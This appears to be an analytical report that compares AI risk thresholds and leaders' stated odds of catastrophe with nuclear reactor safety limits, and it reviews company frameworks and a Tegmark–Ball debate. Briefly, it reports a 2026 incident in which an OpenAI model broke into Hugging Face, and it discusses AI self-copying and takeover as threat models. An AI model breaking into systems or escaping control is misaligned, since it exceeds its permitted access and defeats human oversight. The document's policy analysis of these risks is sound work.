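The worry about low estimates has a nuclear parallel. General Electric's estimate of the chance that an emergency shutdown would fail was hundreds of billions of times lower than the estimate by the regulator's own staff. Experts on AI policy share the worry. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 experts in autumn 2024, and 166 took part, though not all of them answered every question. They rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds averaged 1.54. Of all 98 statements, the highest average (1.56) was for a possible remedy, that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system exceeds a threshold, and the lowest (−1.43) was for the idea that companies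 alone should set the thresholds.

The central recommendation of Koessler and colleagues had less support. Participants from outside the private sector tended to agree that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds (0.70), but those from companies were almost neutral (−0.08). Nearly a third of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical. Schuett and colleagues also did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and they acknowledge that this may have made thresholds seem desirable.

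### Lessons from other industries

*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan for the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank, compared AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. Behrens and Özcan found that in all four industries governments define acceptable risk and companies must show that they meet it. In what they called an inversion of normal oversight, AI companies defined acceptable risk themselves, and governments tested models only if the developers let them.

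They also showed how much the companies' rules differed in October 2024. Anthropic's policy required the company to stop developing a model that could help a science student create a pathogen. OpenAI's policy would have stopped the release of such a model but might have let development continue.

They make one important error in writing that the NRC requires operators to keep core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and large releases below 1 in 1,000,000. The first figure is a benchmark that a plant can miss without losing its licence, and the NRC gave up trying to apply the second in 1993. Their broader finding still holds, because the NRC does set binding rules and inspects plants against them, but most of the legal force comes from those rules and very little from the numbers. The International Center for Future Generations' later *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations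 for the AI Action Summit* urged governments at the Paris summit to agree on standard international thresholds.

Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. Every sector combined estimates of probability with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. The researchers would like the AI industry to do the same, but think today's models are too opaque to support strong guarantees. In one system they propose, developers would model their risks, independent experts would audit the results, and regulators would compare them with preset limits before certifying a model for release. This goes further than the NRC does with its safety goals.

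### Attempts to apply PRA to AI

Such a system needs risk models, and researchers have begun to build them. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) is the most direct attempt to apply the nuclear method to AI. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an analyst starts by listing an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting on the world. The analyst then traces paths forward from these to possible harms, and backward from harms to their causes, much as engineers use event trees and fault trees for a reactor. The analyst also considers how a harm might grow as it spreads through society.

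Malcolm Murray of SaferAI and colleagues have proposed a way to put numbers on such paths. They split an attack into steps, estimate how often each succeeds without AI, and use capability test results to estimate how much an AI model would help. Researchers have applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Ziosi and colleagues still consider the field immature. They doubt that existing risk models cover enough of the ways harm could happen, and point out that estimates for rare disasters may have to come from expert judgement.

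### What companies and governments have committed to

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, checked whether companies had set their own risk limits. They scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Each criterion was scored from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. One or two researchers gave the first scores and two others reviewed them. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

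Scores for stating a risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept, were even lower. Only three companies scored noticeably higher than the rest, and nearly all the others scored below 10%.

| Company | Score for risk tolerance | Harm it aims to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 22% | Catastrophic outcomes, described in words for each type of risk |
| OpenAI | 16% | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
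| xAI | 13% | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, from misuse only |

None of the 12 companies said what probability of such harm it would accept, so readers cannot tell whether xAI, which names the smaller disaster, tolerates more or less risk than OpenAI.

The scores measure how closely the companies' documents match a standard that SaferAI researchers had helped develop, and a company may do more or less than its documents say. SaferAI also helped G42, the company with the third-highest overall score, write its framework. The study covers Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Readers can check for the missing probabilities without accepting the scoring system.

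Some companies instead consider marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. The Anthropic policy that Stelling and colleagues scored allowed the company to consider weakening its safeguards if a competitor had already released something equally dangerous without them. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which each model adds little risk beyond the last while the total keeps rising. The NRC's health objectives are also relative, set at 0.1% of existing risks, but their baseline is all the other accidents and cancers in the country, which one more reactor barely changes.

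Governments have not set numerical thresholds to fill the gap. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects companies to have criteria for acceptable risk and to leave a safety margin, but lets them express their estimates in words, as scores or as probabilities. Ziosi and colleagues cite one of the code's examples, which multiplies a range of probabilities by a range of damage in euros but leaves both ranges blank. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. The law therefore enforces commitments that companies write themselves, which are harder to enforce when they are vague.

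Companies without numerical limits state their limits in words, commonly as "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, the phrase points to a real concern but lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. Google DeepMind ties its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but does not define those terms, as Stelling and colleagues note. A heightened risk could be 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000,000, so the company and an outside reviewer could agree that a model stays within the limit while having very different levels of risk in mind.

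## Reactor limits beside AI leaders' stated odds of catastrophe, 2023 to 2026

AI companies have not stated in their safety policies what probability of disaster they would accept, but several of their leaders and employees have said how likely they think one is. They often call this figure p(doom), short for the probability of doom. Some people use the term for human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explained in 2026.

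### What AI leaders have said

The best-known figure comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, he said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". That could mean something far short of extinction, but others have repeated the figure in stronger terms. In The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), a podcast interview, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described it as an extinction risk of up to 25%.

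Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, has put the risk at about 20%. The figure for Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, is 10%, but it is the least certain of the three. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, Whitworth's December 2025 newspaper interview with Russell, reports the figure without saying when or where Pichai gave it.

In 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed a colleague who had resigned and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) under control. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC in December 2024 that the chance of human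 extinction within 30 years was 10% to 20%.

| Who | Stated odds | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not reported |
| Elon Musk, xAI | About 20% | Catastrophe, not defined | Not reported |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | 10% | Catastrophe, not defined | Not reported |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction | 10 years |
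| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% to 20% | Human extinction | 30 years |

Some of these odds may also depend on unstated conditions. In Gardels's July 2026 article *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Russell says that AI chief executives put the chance of extinction at 10, 20, 25 or "even 50%" if they succeed in building artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches human abilities in every area. Someone who doubts that AGI will arrive soon could accept those odds and still think the risk over the next ten years is small. The odds also concern future systems. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Axios cites, found that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control.

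### Russell's comparison with reactors

Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, has done more than anyone to compare these odds with reactor limits. At first he used no numbers. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), he told a US Senate forum that developers should have to show regulators that their systems are safe before release, as makers of reactors, aircraft and medicines do. He conceded that "safe" was too vague a requirement, and proposed that developers start by proving that their systems would not do certain plainly unacceptable things, such as copying themselves onto other computers.

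By December 2025 Russell had a number. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, carries a statement from him as one of its reviewers. He wanted proof that companies could reduce the yearly risk of losing control of AI to 1 in 100 million, "in line with nuclear reactor requirements". He gave Whitworth the reasoning in the same month:

- An acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year.
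- Extinction is worse, so an acceptable chance of it is between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion.
- AI systems are therefore 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow.

Russell's figure of one meltdown per 10 million reactor-years misstates US practice. The NRC's benchmark for core damage is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, which is 1,000 times more permissive. The figure doesn't fit experience either. If meltdowns were that rare, the chance of even one in the world's roughly 20,000 reactor-years would have been about 1 in 500.

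Russell's own figure has also changed. Koch reports in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* that Russell used 1 in a million at a conference in Munich in January 2026. A month later, at a summit in New Delhi, he went back to 1 in 10 million, according to the unsigned article *AI Safety Concerns Highlighted at New Delhi Summit*.

Regulators have used both numbers, but for worse events than a meltdown. The NRC's abandoned guideline for a large radioactive release was one in a million. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, in its safety principles, sets an objective of one in 10 million for accidents that kill 100 people or more. Russell may have had such a figure in mind. In any case, a disaster that kills many people is a better starting point for reasoning about extinction than a damaged core.

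In his last step, he didn't tell Whitworth what risk he was assuming for AI, but his figures imply 0.1% a year, because 100,000 times 1 in 100 million is 1 in 1,000, and so is a million times 1 in a billion. That is far below what the chief executives' odds imply unless those odds are spread over a century or more. In Munich he instead divided 1 in 10 by 1 in 100 million and concluded that AI was off by a factor of 10 million. This exaggerates the gap because it compares a chance with no stated period to what is elsewhere a yearly limit.

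If we correct the meltdown figure to 1 in 10,000 and keep the rest of Russell's argument, the limit for extinction becomes 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million a year. The 0.1% a year that he assumed for AI would be 100 to 1,000 times that limit. These multiples are 1,000 times smaller than his, but they still support his conclusion.

### The odds as yearly risks

Reactor limits are annual, so a fair comparison has to spread each p(doom) over a period of years. The simplest way is to divide it evenly, which turns a 10% chance into about 1% a year over ten years, or about 0.33% a year over thirty. The table shows how many times larger each annual chance is than each reactor figure.

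| Reactor figure, per year | 10% over 10 years | 25% over 10 years | 10% over 30 years | 25% over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage benchmark, 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 250 | 33 | 83 |
| Large early release (LERF), 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 330 | 830 |
| Large-release guideline, 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 25,000 | 3,300 | 8,300 |
| Prompt-death objective (QHO), 5 in 10 million | 20,000 | 50,000 | 6,700 | 17,000 |

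The choice of row matters much more than the choice of period. Core damage is the most quoted figure but the least suitable, because it counts wrecked reactors rather than deaths. A closer AI counterpart to core damage might be the July 2026 incident that prompted Gardels' article. Control failed but nobody died when an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The core damage row also compares the whole AI industry with a single reactor. A fleet of 100 reactors at the benchmark would have about a 1% chance of core damage each year, the same as a 10% p(doom) spread over ten years. The factor of 100 disappears in this comparison, leaving only the difference in severity between losing a reactor and losing everyone.

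The prompt-death objective has the closest matching unit because it limits one person's yearly chance of death. Extinction would kill everybody, so each person's chance of dying in it equals the chance that it happens. The number of reactors hardly affects this comparison, since few people live within a mile of more than one plant. The objective is one-thousandth of an American's total risk of accidental death. A 1% yearly chance of extinction would be 20 times that total.

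Spreading the odds evenly across years is a simplification. If the danger comes mainly from superintelligence, the risk may be close to zero until someone builds such a system and very high soon afterwards. It may also be concentrated in a single event, with little risk in later years if humanity survives. Comparing total risk avoids any assumption about timing. Someone who lived for 60 years beside a plant exactly at the prompt-death limit would run a total risk of 3 in 100,000. A 10% chance of extinction is about 3,300 times that.

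### Whether p(doom) is an estimate of risk

These ratios take the stated odds at face value, though the people who state them often don't. Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, also considers every such number a wild guess, but thinks AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, puts the probability of doom at 99.99%. Axios notes that a figure of 10% inside an AI company can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

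A core damage frequency is also uncertain, but others can check the failure rates behind it. Nobody can break Amodei's 25% into steps and check each one. Motives also make these estimates harder to interpret. Commentators read Hubinger's statement either as a blunder or as marketing by fear, because it came weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public. The usual worry is that companies will give low estimates, so these high ones are somewhat more credible as sincere beliefs, though that doesn't make them accurate.

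Still, the uncertainty doesn't make the risk acceptable, because under the NRC's rule of using mean estimates, a small chance of a high risk counts. A sceptic might be 90% sure that the talk of extinction is groundless but allow a 10% chance that Hubinger's figure of 10% in a decade is right. The sceptic's mean estimate would then be 1% in a decade, or 0.1% a year, which is still 2,000 times the prompt-death objective. Meeting the objective over ten years would require an estimate of no more than 1 in 200,000, which no one can distinguish from 1 in 2,000 by intuition.

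This makes the ratios less reliable and strengthens the case for asking developers for evidence. The stated odds show that several of the people best placed to know don't believe the risk is anywhere near as low as a reactor's, but they cannot establish that AI exceeds a reactor limit by 20,000 times or any other factor.

Russell makes a similar point about the burden of proof. According to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), a summary of a January webinar, he said that technology companies object to any limit on risk because they don't know how to comply with one. He said this argument "wouldn't go down too well" for nuclear power stations or medicines. He compared the AI industry to an airline that breeds giant birds to carry passengers and offers no guarantees because nobody knows how the birds work.

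If nobody can measure the risk of a model trained by current methods, a limit of 1 in 100 million a year effectively bans building very powerful models that way. Russell accepts this and suggests that training huge opaque models may be the wrong way to build AI for high-stakes uses. The NRC had a similar but milder problem measuring risk, and it could fall back on its engineering rules.

### How strict a limit on extinction should be

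The NRC's goals contain no limit for extinction, or even for the size of a disaster. Russell makes the limit for extinction 10 to 100 times stricter than the limit for a meltdown, a judgement for which he gives no calculation. His limit may look too lenient, since extinction would kill about 8 billion people and prevent all future generations.

Reactor policy can also be used to derive a limit within Russell's range. If the prompt-death objective applied to every person on Earth, it would allow a 1 in 2 million chance of extinction a year. In 1980, the NRC's advisory committee proposed raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, which would make each of 8 billion deaths count about 96 times as much as a single death. Dividing the limit by 96 gives roughly 1 in 190 million a year.

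The committee did not intend its formula for disasters this large, and the result depends heavily on the exponent. An exponent of 1.1 gives a limit of about 1 in 20 million, while 1.3 gives about 1 in 2 billion. The calculation also ignores people not yet born. Still, it shows that Russell's limit is not wildly out of line with how regulators once thought about disasters, even though he started from an incorrect meltdown figure.

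The benefits of AI could justify a looser limit than the one for reactors. People accept some risk from reactors because they want the electricity, and Koch reports that Russell himself, speaking in Munich, gave the clear benefit as part of the reason. A single power plant is one of many sources of energy, while advanced AI might bring far greater benefits, including cures for common diseases, and could save millions of lives.

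Such benefits could justify a risk limit much looser than the NRC's, but hardly the odds that Hubinger gives for the next decade. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. A 1% yearly chance of extinction amounts to an average of 80 million deaths a year, more than an AI could offset even by preventing every other death. At 0.1% a year the average is 8 million, which a sufficiently useful AI might offset. This calculation treats extinction as no worse than the same number of separate deaths, which few people would accept.

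Whether the risk is worth taking also depends on whether the benefits require it. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, argues that most don't. In *Superintelligence*, a late 2025 debate on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he cited self-driving cars and AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, as tools that bring large benefits without the danger of an AI takeover. If he is right, only the benefits that superintelligence would add to those of such tools count in its favour.

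The public has also had less say over the risk from AI than over the risk from reactors. Russell told the news agency AFP in February 2026 that governments were letting companies play "Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). Few of a reactor's neighbours individually agreed to its risk either, but a public body set the safety goals after holding workshops and publishing drafts. Nobody has set goals in this way for the risk of extinction from AI.

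### Tegmark and Ball on proof of safety

Tegmark's opponent in the debate was Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. They argued about a statement from Tegmark's institute calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Tegmark wanted companies to have to show a regulator that their most powerful systems are safe, much as drug makers do.

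Ball replied that regulators don't generally ask for proof of overall safety, because nobody can prove a negative. The US aviation regulator requires specific statements about a plane's parts, such as what the turbine blades are made of, and about how the firms that make them manage risk, rather than proof that the plane will never crash. Tegmark agreed about the details but said that the government still wants to know the overall failure rate. He said that the law requires a company that wants to build a reactor to calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below 1 in 10,000 years before it may start building.

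Ball was more accurate about reactors. Tegmark had the right number, but it is only a benchmark, and a licence depends on many specific rules. Tegmark's description fits the optional Part 53 framework somewhat better, because applicants under it must propose an objective for overall risk.

Ball's argument is hard to apply to AI. Specific statements about parts can stand in for overall safety only when engineers know how the parts contribute to it, as they do for turbine blades but not for the internal workings of an AI model. Ball acknowledged that suitable statements are hard to find for such general systems, but concluded that standards should wait for experience. Tegmark concluded from the same difficulty that superintelligence should not be built yet, because the first mistake could leave no chance to learn from it.

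The host, Liron Shapira, then asked both for their p(doom), specifying an extinction-scale catastrophe after ten years without further regulation. Ball said 0.01% "or something like that". Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% without something like a drug regulator for AI, but he was optimistic because he expected governments to act. According to Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, Ball later wrote that he had made his number up on the spot because he considers the concept unserious. Labenz could not get his own estimate below 1%.

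Ball offered 0.01% as a way of saying "very unlikely", and he says it deserves no weight as an estimate. But even 0.01% over ten years is 1 in 100,000 a year, which is 20 times the NRC's prompt-death objective for people living near a reactor.

Ball had better reasons than his p(doom) for opposing a regulator. He expected that a body with power to block AI models would soon use it to prevent job losses and other disruption, under pressure from industries that AI threatens. But he accepted that lawsuits cannot deal with the worst disasters, because the damages would exceed what any company owns. He said he would support using a test for catastrophic risk if somebody could define one with an acceptable threshold, and he thought the companies would probably run it without a law. Tegmark said he would be happy to start with one requirement, a good quantitative case that a system will not overthrow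 the US government. He doubted that anyone could yet make such a case for superintelligence, and would rather wait 20 years for one than go ahead without it.
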